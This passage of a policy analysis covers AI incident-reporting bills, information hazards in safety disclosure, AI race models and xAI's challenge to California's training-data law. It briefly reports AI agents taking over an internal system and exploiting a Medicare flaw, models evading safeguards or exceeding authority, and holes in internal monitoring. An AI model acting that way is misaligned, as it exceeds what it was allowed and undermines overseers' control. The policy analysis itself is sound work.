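The bills differ in whom they cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the basis for its draft bill, would cover a company that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Both would cover a start-up that spends heavily before it has many customers. The FRONTIER Act's fines for failing to report an incident also apply to smaller frontier developers, whereas the state laws exempt them from such fines.

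None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, when it had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees that day. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

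The alliance behind the bill has since weakened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. Her version would require reports of more kinds of incident and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The original would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, while hers would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

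Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. A stricter bill has better prospects in the next Congress because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But they will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there to overcome opposition. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, would also have to sign the bill.

The other federal proposals had made less progress. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). S. 5601, introduced on 29 September, went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. In early November, the law firm Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft that would override some state laws on incident reporting.

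California may act sooner. In order N-9-26, Newsom asked how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", in the words of CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Both companies' letters supported wider reporting, including cases where a model gets around its safeguards or exceeds its authority. The state's recommendations, which Newsom presented in Washington on 18 November, also support wider reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what developers would have to disclose.

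The recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Licensed outside organisations would assess models continually and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026).

None of this is binding until the legislature passes a law, and lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to write "full incident reporting" into law. The new deadline would be a day shorter than New York's, but if it still ran only from the discovery of an incident, a developer that did not look for incidents could keep missing them.

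## When can sharing safety information make people less safe?

California's advisers want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A regulator could use the figure to judge how soon a company's models might improve sharply, but rivals could respond by automating their own research faster. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

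Safety information can do harm mainly by helping someone carry out an attack or by leading developers to compete harder and take less care. Removing the details from a report protects against attacks much better than against heightened competition, because attackers usually need details, such as the exact location of a weakness in a program, while competitors may need only to know that something is possible.

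### Software flaws that nobody has repaired

A description of a software flaw helps both the people who have to repair it and the people who want to exploit it. Security researchers deal with this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time, often 90 days, to write and distribute a repair, and then publishes the details. The published details show users why they should install the repair and help other programmers avoid the same mistake.

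Suppose criminals have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw by themselves in any 60 days. Publishing the flaw immediately would reveal it to all of them. If the finder tells the maker privately and the repair takes 60 days, users face only the 10% risk. The finder sets a deadline because, if the maker did nothing for a year, the risk would grow to about 47% and users would not know to protect themselves.

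The rules of vulnerability disclosure cover flaws but not the events that reveal them, so a developer can follow the rules without disclosing an AI incident. For example, when OpenAI reported a flaw to a software maker on 6 July, the public could not have learned from the eventual repair notice that OpenAI's own agents had taken control of an internal system.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws of this kind in 2026, and Anthropic restricted access to the model. Coordinated disclosure of a single flaw works the same way whether a person or a model found it, but the process becomes difficult when a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

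Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in software whose maintainers can repair ten a week. If the finder publishes everything on schedule after 90 days, attackers will learn of about 870 unrepaired flaws. If it waits for the last repair, some users will remain exposed for almost two years, and somebody else's model may find the same flaws in the meantime. The finder would do better to report the worst flaws first, send the rest in batches the maintainers can handle, and help write the repairs. Each flaw would then need its own deadline, running from the day its maintainers could reasonably start work.

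The model itself is also a hazard. A list of flaws becomes less dangerous as makers repair them, but anybody who has the model can produce a new list. Restricting access to the model follows the same reasoning as coordinated disclosure, since it lets defenders search their own systems before attackers get the same ability. Their head start lasts only until another developer sells an equally good model or releases its weights.

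Limiting access to a small group also leaves out many defenders. A large software company has security staff who can use such a model, while a small hospital depends on products that other people maintain. The hospital benefits if the companies with access repair those products, but it cannot use the model to check its own systems. The company that holds the model decides who gets access, which raises the question of who should approve those decisions.

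*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that software's system of reporting and patching flaws suits AI only in part. It works for a specific application, such as a medical system, where engineers can trace a fault to particular code or data. But if a general-purpose model has unexpectedly learned to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the paper argues, its developer cannot patch the ability away without fully retraining the model. This claim is a little too strong for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can add filters or withdraw the model. It is much more convincing for an open-weight model, since copies may already be on thousands of computers.

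Anthropic's early publication of Mythos's test results, including the leap in hacking ability, shows that a developer can warn people without revealing specific security flaws. The results gave defenders reason to repair known problems sooner and prepare for more attacks, without showing criminals where to attack. Every other developer also learned what a model could now do, so the announcement carried more risk of speeding up a race between developers than of helping criminals.

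### Biological tests and descriptions of safeguards

A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix to every user, but a new vaccine or treatment takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Some biological details might therefore stay dangerous for years, and a rule of publishing after the fix would give no useful date.

A developer can still disclose a good deal about its biological tests. The public needs to know how much, if at all, the model improved people's performance, what that performance was compared with, and whether the result crossed the level at which the company had promised stronger safeguards. It does not need the questions, the model's answers, or an account of which steps the testers found hardest, since knowing the hardest steps would show an attacker where to seek help. Withholding the questions also keeps the test useful, because a later model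 might otherwise learn the answers during training.

When a developer withholds its test questions, readers cannot judge whether they were any good. A model might fail an easy test because the developer asked the questions poorly, or pass a test that looks hard because the answers were in a textbook. Someone outside the company has to see the full test, even if that person can publish only a conclusion.

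Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices from safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, for example by training it on a written set of principles, while safeguards catch particular violations by a hostile user or a misaligned model. Describing a safeguard such as a monitor or filter might reveal a specific weakness, but describing an alignment practice generally will not.

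Whether sharing is safe also depends on the level of detail. A company could safely announce that it monitors all its internal agents and that a person reviews serious alerts within an hour, but it would be unwise to publish the patterns that set off an alert or the hours when nobody is on duty. The risk may come from the monitored models themselves, since anything the company publishes could end up in their training data.

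### How long does secrecy protect anyone?

Advocates of openness reply that secrets rarely last and that secrecy also harms defenders. Anyone with an account can test a public model's safeguards by trial and error. Even wartime secrets get out. Spying, for example, probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Secrecy also leaves the people who could fix a weakness unaware of it. The operator of Australia's Medicare portal did not know for twelve weeks about a flaw that an AI agent had already used.

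Cryptographers have a rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a safeguard that stops working once somebody describes it is inadequate. The rule is a sensible goal for AI developers, but their present safeguards do not meet it. METR's tester found new holes in Anthropic's internal monitoring within three weeks, and publishing them before Anthropic had closed them would not have made anyone safer.

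The case for sharing safety information is strongest where defenders can act on it quickly. If a software maker can repair a flaw in a month, a month of secrecy is usually enough. Similarly, an AI developer can close most gaps in a monitor within weeks and describe them afterwards. The case is weakest for details of biological weapons, because an attacker might need only a few facts while defenders need years of work. Even then, it supports telling vaccine researchers and health officials, who can start that work without the details being made public.

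### Sorting information about internal use

Charnock and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to models that developers use internally. They sort what a developer might disclose into four categories and give the benefit, the risk and a remedy for each.

| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; relation to public models; share of computing power | Shows how dangerous internal models may be and how fast they are improving | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up; frequent testing is a burden | Tell regulators and auditors first; publish later or in summary |
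| Usage | Tasks; time without human steering; share of changes that people review | Shows how much damage an accident could do | Reveals working methods; brings bad publicity | Publish the kinds of task; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors; stress tests; scores on tests for misalignment | Lets experts find weaknesses | Exposes safeguards; embarrasses the company | Redact public reports; send details through secure channels |
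| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; plans for bad behaviour | Shows whether the company controls its models and staff | Embarrasses the company; discourages self-criticism; gives rivals an excuse | Publish summaries; allow confidential reviews |

The share of computing power matters because a model can often do more with more time to work on a problem, so outsiders who know only how much computing power went into training may underestimate what a company can do with the model internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a normalised or general figure and giving exact numbers to regulators, or to outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements. They think this is feasible because Anthropic has already published a comparable summary figure, an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview.

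One proposal would limit the testing burden by having companies report scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A short delay before publishing which internal and public models belong to the same family would protect a product launch. OpenAI has released this sort of information in earlier system cards.

Companies have already made public some information about how they use their own models. For example, OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. This disclosure reveals that a model helps build its successors, which is important for safety, but includes little that a rival could copy.

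Governance information is often safe to publish because it concerns people and procedures. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. Outsiders can now ask whether one day was enough. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might point to a competitor's weak procedures to argue that its own need no improvement.

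Of the risks in the table, mainly exposed safeguards and faster competition endanger the public. Embarrassment and lost trade secrets mainly hurt the company, unless a secret also makes dangerous models easier to build. A developer that asks to withhold something should have to say which of these risks it fears. Charnock and colleagues offer much the same remedy for all these risks, which could let a company use a security argument to hide an embarrassing fact.

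They name four disclosures that they would put first:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- which safety measures protect internal use
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

They consider these useful and easy to provide. The third is in the category where they see the clearest security risk, so it makes sense only as a general list of measures. The fourth is probably the best. It could be a single percentage, an attacker would learn almost nothing from it, and a sudden fall would be a clear warning that people were losing oversight.

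The paper does not estimate what its proposals would cost, and it acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify a report. It predicts that developers would have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That is optimistic, because the record deters a company only if somebody eventually learns the truth, and internal use leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. After the paper was submitted, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) allowed a better check by giving METR access to their strongest internal models so that it could assess the risks across all of them.

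### How knowing about a rival can raise the risk

The second kind of harm can happen without an attacker. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a simple model of teams racing to develop a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its system has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

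A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Let D be the leader's advantage in skill over the second team. If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more.

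| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An example shows where the formula comes from. If D = 0.3, e = 1 and the leader tries a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it by choosing any level below 0.3. It will do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3. The second team could then draw level only by abandoning every precaution, and would cause a disaster if it won.

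Now suppose e = 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below 0.3, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.3, so it lets the leader win. The lead is the same, but halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 0.7 to 0.4.

These figures assume a known lead. To find out whether knowledge itself is dangerous, Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows anyone's skill, even its own; each team knows only its own; and all teams know everything. Skill varies evenly between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill counts for more than recklessness. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

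| Maximum skill | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but companies that test their own models every week cannot realistically choose it. The relevant comparison for disclosure is therefore between the last two columns.

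In the third row, a team that knows only its own skill takes risks if that skill is below 2. The more skilled team wins, so the winner has taken risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. When both skills are public, the winner takes risks whenever the gap is less than 1, which happens 44% of the time. This includes closely matched teams that are both above 2, which would have been careful if each had known only its own skill.

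The last row shows the opposite. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as the teams know more, but the results include an exception when enmity is low and skill matters little. A weak team that knows it is behind, and does not much mind losing, lets the leader proceed carefully. If it did not know the leader's position, it might cut corners to try to win.

The model is greatly simplified, with a single race and one winner, no regulator able to stop a reckless team, and victory always going to the team with the better score. It cannot be used to estimate the danger from a real disclosure, but it gives a reason to check whether the information would show two rivals that they are nearly level.

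### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. In their model of two states developing a dangerous technology, the state with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, that probability is 57% if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the probability approaches 100% and the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

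In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities increases the danger if m is above 6 and reduces it if m is below 6. When luck matters, cutting corners improves a state's chances only slightly, so two rivals that know they are evenly matched both become more careful. A state that knows it is weak but doesn't know its rival's strength has a persistent reason to gamble. Public information helps most with that state, because the state may learn that it has already lost the race.

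The remaining danger depends heavily on whether the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. If each side runs risky tests along the way, the total risk rises, partly because neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. AI development is closer to this situation than to a single launch by a single winner, since a company in third place can also lose control of a model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with two examples from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They cite the launch of the satellite Sputnik,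 also in October 1957, as an example of the opposite effect, in which a public demonstration between close rivals set off a race. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The examples don't fit the theory as well as this suggests. A Soviet long-range missile carried Sputnik into orbit, so the missile race was less private than the comparison requires. The United States also kept building after it discovered its lead, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, although a leader that can see a wide gap should have less reason to hurry. The cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are too few to show how often each occurs.

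Other work also complicates the idea that a visible gap makes competitors more cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might encourage a confident front-runner to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. That result supports telling a weak rival that it is behind, but not giving it the means to catch up. According to *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can also, under some conditions, share other discoveries in return for a rival's promise to give up a dangerous one. Companies would have to reconcile such an agreement with competition law.

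Evidence from human behaviour is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a simplified race. Players did not behave significantly differently at the two levels of risk, and their general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices, so neither of the two pre-registered hypotheses was supported. Their position in the race and their rivals' moves seemed to matter more. The researchers had not set out to test this, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it is right, news that a competitor has skipped a safety test could do harm even if it contains no information about the competitor's models.

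Emery-Xu and colleagues advise openness early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy about capabilities near the end, when a small lead decides the result. Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead is in the AI race. In 2023 they warned that hype about rapid AI progress could increase risk. Since then, Anthropic has reported that its models lead about a quarter of its research and development. If AI systems speed up the building of better ones, a lead of a few months could grow, which would weaken the case for publishing detailed comparisons of capabilities.

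In these models, the danger comes from rivals learning about one another. That is a better reason to limit who receives the information than to withhold it altogether. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report to a regulator unless it leaks, and the report gives someone outside the race a chance to intervene.

### Safety methods and other kinds of openness

The three situations that Armstrong and colleagues compared differed only in what teams knew about skill, so their result is not evidence against sharing ways to make AI safer. If anything, the model suggests that better methods would help. Suppose a new technique halves the speed that a team loses for each unit of safety, and both teams have it. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can now choose safety of 0.6 instead of 0.3 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

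The leader could reach the same 0.6 without sharing the technique, so in this simple race it has no safety reason to share. But the model omits two possibilities. The second team might win through luck, as Emery-Xu and colleagues allow, or it might run a dangerous system without winning. In either case, everybody is safer if the second team has the technique too.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness as several separate choices. His main concern is that publishing code and algorithms would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race to build advanced AI. If an advanced system needed six more months of work to make it controllable, a developer only one month ahead could not pause to do that work without losing its lead. It would be equally hard for that developer to adopt a safety measure that made the system much slower.

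Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also suggests that outsiders can contribute more to safety than to performance. A team soon finds out if its model is less capable than hoped, because the model fails at its tasks, but the team can believe for a long time that an unsafe model is safe. Critics who do not share the team's optimism are therefore especially useful. However, he adds that the work of an exceptionally careful and public-spirited team could lose its focus if less conscientious people joined in.

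He is more ambivalent about openness on capabilities. Governments and the public can prepare better if they know what AI can do and what developers expect next, but this knowledge may also intensify competition. Openness about a developer's goals and governance is generally welcome, partly because losing may bother rivals less if they expect to share in the winner's success. In the race model this would lower e, so publishing a credible promise to share the benefits could reduce the danger as much as doubling the leader's advantage.

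Publishing ideas long before the final stage does little harm, because they would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and become secretive later, but everybody would know this, so its early openness would not be a reliable promise to share what it eventually builds.

Deciding whether to share a method is difficult when it improves both safety and performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, help one rival more than another, or expose sensitive technology. For example, a technique that makes models follow instructions reliably makes them both easier to control and more useful. A test for whether a model is hiding its abilities is less risky to share, because a rival gains little commercially from running it. Developers could publish such tests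 early and in full, but withhold their own unreleased models' scores.

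## When does compulsory disclosure harm competition?

Some of the information that governments ask for is worth a lot to a developer's competitors. Requiring its disclosure can pass one company's advantage to its rivals, which weakens every company's reason to invest in the next advance. A developer loses little by publishing a safety test, because the test has little value to a rival. The cost of complying with a disclosure rule can also be a heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one. If established companies help write the rule, it may protect them from newcomers.

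Training data (the text, images and other material a model learns from) is a good test of the first problem. Since January 2026, California has required developers to describe their training data, and one developer has challenged the law in court.

### What California asks about training data

The law, AB 2013, covers almost any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer had to post documentation on its website by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, which covers twelve topics:

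- the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, the period of collection, and the date of first use
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough, and their types
- whether the data includes personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent
- how the data serves the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or altered it, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated

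Systems solely for cybersecurity or flying aircraft are exempt, and so are those built for national security and available only to federal agencies.

An earlier draft of California's AB 2013 required a "description of each dataset"; the final law requires a summary instead. The law firm ECJ reads this change as recognition that a developer's choice of datasets might be proprietary. But ECJ also argues that a single summary of all the datasets might defeat the law's purpose, since a list of sources would not show who supplied what. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* adds that the law specifies no penalty or enforcement procedure.

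### xAI's case for secrecy

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argue that models differ largely because of the data behind them. Many developers train on legal documents from court websites, for example. One that also finds a less obvious source of legal texts has an advantage, which lasts only until its rivals learn of the source. xAI claims the same protection for the size of its datasets and for its methods of cleaning them.

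Whether compulsory disclosure harms competition depends heavily on how quickly rivals can copy what is disclosed. Suppose a developer can assemble an unusual dataset for $30 million and expects that, if no rival has anything similar, it will bring in $50 million of extra profit, spread evenly over two years. The dataset pays for itself after about 14 months. If disclosure lets rivals catch up within six months, the developer earns only $12.5 million and would have done better not to start. If the developer has to disclose only that it used "licensed legal documents", and rivals need 18 months to find and license an equivalent, it earns $37.5 million and the project is still worthwhile.

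Rivals may also be unable to use a source they know about because the developer has an exclusive licence to it. Public websites are the sources they could copy fastest, but they could have found many of those on their own. xAI's best answer is that its selection of sources is secret, since a new combination of public sources can qualify as a trade secret.

xAI bases a constitutional claim on this. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. xAI argues that publication destroys a secret, so California is taking its property and has to pay. It adds that it began investing in early 2023, before the bill was introduced.

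The *Monsanto* decision gives xAI only limited support. The court found that Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted knowing that the government might disclose it. A taking was possible only where the law had guaranteed confidentiality when the data was submitted. By that reasoning, xAI has a better argument about Grok-1, which it released in 2023, than about a model it starts training today.

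In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found the trade-secret claim too general. xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. It is hard for a company to prove it has a secret without revealing it, but courts can receive such evidence in confidence. xAI itself cited a court order that protects training data in a copyright case against OpenAI.

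xAI also posted a short disclosure the day after it sued, which it says reveals no trade secrets. If California accepts that version, the law will have cost xAI little and told the public little. The state has not promised to accept it.

### Can a state make a company speak?

xAI's other main claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. The result depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under "strict scrutiny", the state must show that it has a compelling reason and that the law is narrowly written to serve it, and few laws survive. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. California wants a more lenient test still.

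Bernal applied the intermediate test because the law gives potential buyers information about a product. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use such information, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. But he thought further evidence might show that the summaries were of limited use or that the law demanded too much. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

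xAI appealed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. If California wins this appeal, xAI can still pursue the lawsuit itself.

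Congress could end the dispute first. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft whose safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, would override for three years state laws on how developers build models. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws affected.

If xAI wins its appeal on broad free speech grounds, the ruling could also endanger the disclosure rules in safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based on trade secrets or the law's vague wording would probably threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win. He worries more about the consequences if companies routinely ask courts to suspend AI laws.

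Safety laws may be more exposed to a free-speech challenge than AB 2013, because a conclusion that a model poses little catastrophic risk is a judgement, unlike the number of data points in a dataset, which is a fact. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a Californian rule that made companies assess how their services might harm children, partly because it required them to "opine" on the risk. The court applied the First Amendment even though the assessments went only to the government, so reporting to a regulator in confidence would not avoid the problem. California could reply that SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their own methods and results, without dictating their opinions about them.

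### The European summary

The EU's AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model on the European market. The summary is meant to be broad in scope but not technically detailed, so that copyright holders can enforce their rights while developers keep their trade secrets. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template that specifies what developers must disclose.

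| | California's AB 2013 | The EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | "Sources or owners", with no set level of detail | Names of the large ones |
| Data collected from websites | As above | The top 10% of internet domains, by amount of content |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data, and its sources or owners | Whether the developer has licences, and the types of data |
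| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Smaller companies | No concession | The top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |

The top of the European template's size band is 10,000 times the bottom, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), so a rival would learn almost nothing from it. The template also addresses one of xAI's better complaints about AB 2013, that a developer cannot tell whether its summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

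The list of domains reveals more, but it omits many of the small, unusual sites that may be a developer's cleverest choices. A developer that collected text from a million domains would list 100,000 of them. The list would probably include a newspaper's site but not an illustrator's small personal one. California's AB 2013 would not help the illustrator either, because it does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

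*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of access that would suit the illustrator better. A person submits a document, and the developer answers only whether it was in the training data. Rivals would learn less from this than from a full inventory, though they could submit documents they guess were used. This kind of check works best for long and distinctive documents, because short passages may appear in many places.

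### How much of this is about safety?

xAI's motion points out that AB 2013 does not require developers to warn anyone of the dangers of their products. That is a fair criticism of the law as a safety measure, though its legislators mainly wanted to inform consumers. Training data can certainly affect safety. Bommasani and colleagues mention datasets that contain images of child sexual abuse and datasets that an attacker could poison. But a developer could cover all twelve topics without revealing whether it had checked for either.

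Some of the answers are also predictable. A developer that has collected text from millions of websites has almost certainly collected personal information, so readers learn very little from its "yes". Outsiders would also struggle to catch a false answer. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, so testing the finished model may not reveal whether the document was in the training data. Testing cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

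A government interested in safety would instead ask whether the developer removed instructions for making dangerous pathogens, and whether the training data included questions from its safety tests, so that the model had already seen the answers. It would also ask which model produced any synthetic data. AB 2013 requires developers to say only whether they used synthetic data, but if the model that produced it turned out to be compromised, investigators would need that model's name to trace the damage. Developers could answer all of these questions without listing the websites their data came from or their data licences.

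The dispute over AB 2013 is therefore a poor guide to safety disclosure in general, because a company with a strong case for keeping its data sources secret can still have no case for hiding a break-in by its agents.

### The burden on small firms

Much of the cost of reporting is the same whatever a company's revenue. A report that takes $500,000 worth of engineers' and lawyers' time would use 25% of a start-up's $2 million revenue, but only 0.0025% of a larger company's $20 billion.

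In *AI Model Facts*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that compulsory disclosure can harm competition. An inaccurate disclosure can bring penalties, so companies spend heavily to avoid errors. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none and would have to take people away from building its product. If each state also requires something different, the start-up has to do the work several times. Perault concludes that mandates could make AI markets more concentrated, and that a government should impose one only if the public benefit clearly outweighs the cost to start-ups.

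Andreessen Horowitz makes money when start-ups succeed and has invested in xAI, so it has an interest in light rules for small developers and at least one large one. Perault's argument about fixed costs is still sound, although he does not estimate them.

Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet for each new model. It could list the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and scores on standard tests. The sheet would be cheap to produce and would help some customers, but it would contain almost no information about the model's dangers. Perault would leave any further disclosure voluntary.

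Supporters of the state frontier laws reply that the $500 million revenue threshold already spares small firms most of the duties. The computing threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts most of them entirely. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model at the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which few small firms could afford.

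This reply works for those laws but not for AB 2013, which has no revenue or computing threshold. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) notes that the law covers all generative AI, not just high-risk systems, and applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" one. A company of five people that adapts a free model and offers it to Californians may have to post a summary of the training data. Perault objects that such a company cannot know how the original developer trained the model, so its disclosure may be wrong. Bernal did not decide how far the law covers systems built by others, because xAI had not shown that it had any such systems. Perault's argument is strongest here, and legislators could answer it by asking the smaller company to describe only the data it added.

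Disclosure duties can also affect exempt firms through their contracts. A large developer that has to name the sources of its data will probably make a small supplier document them and accept liability for mistakes. One that has 72 hours to report an incident might require its business customers to alert it within 24. Complying with these clauses costs money, and a small firm has little power to negotiate them. The clauses usually require less than the law does, though, because the customer or supplier has to provide only the facts that the large developer lacks. A government could reduce the cost by publishing a standard form.

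Later amendments could also bring smaller firms under the law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, including that of a large developer. Legislators could lower the revenue threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would, although that bill's separate spending test would still exclude firms that are small by ordinary standards.

The computing threshold could come to cover smaller firms even if nobody amended it. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the $140 million training run would cost less than $9 million after ten years. A start-up could then become a frontier developer, with the lighter duties that apply to those with low revenue. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace the measure as well as the number, which would help if computing power stopped being a good sign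 of danger.

### Do the rules protect established companies?

Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena. The developers' support may be self-interested. If an audit costs an established company $5 million a year but keeps out a competitor that would have taken $50 million of its profits, the company gains from the rule even if the audits never find anything.

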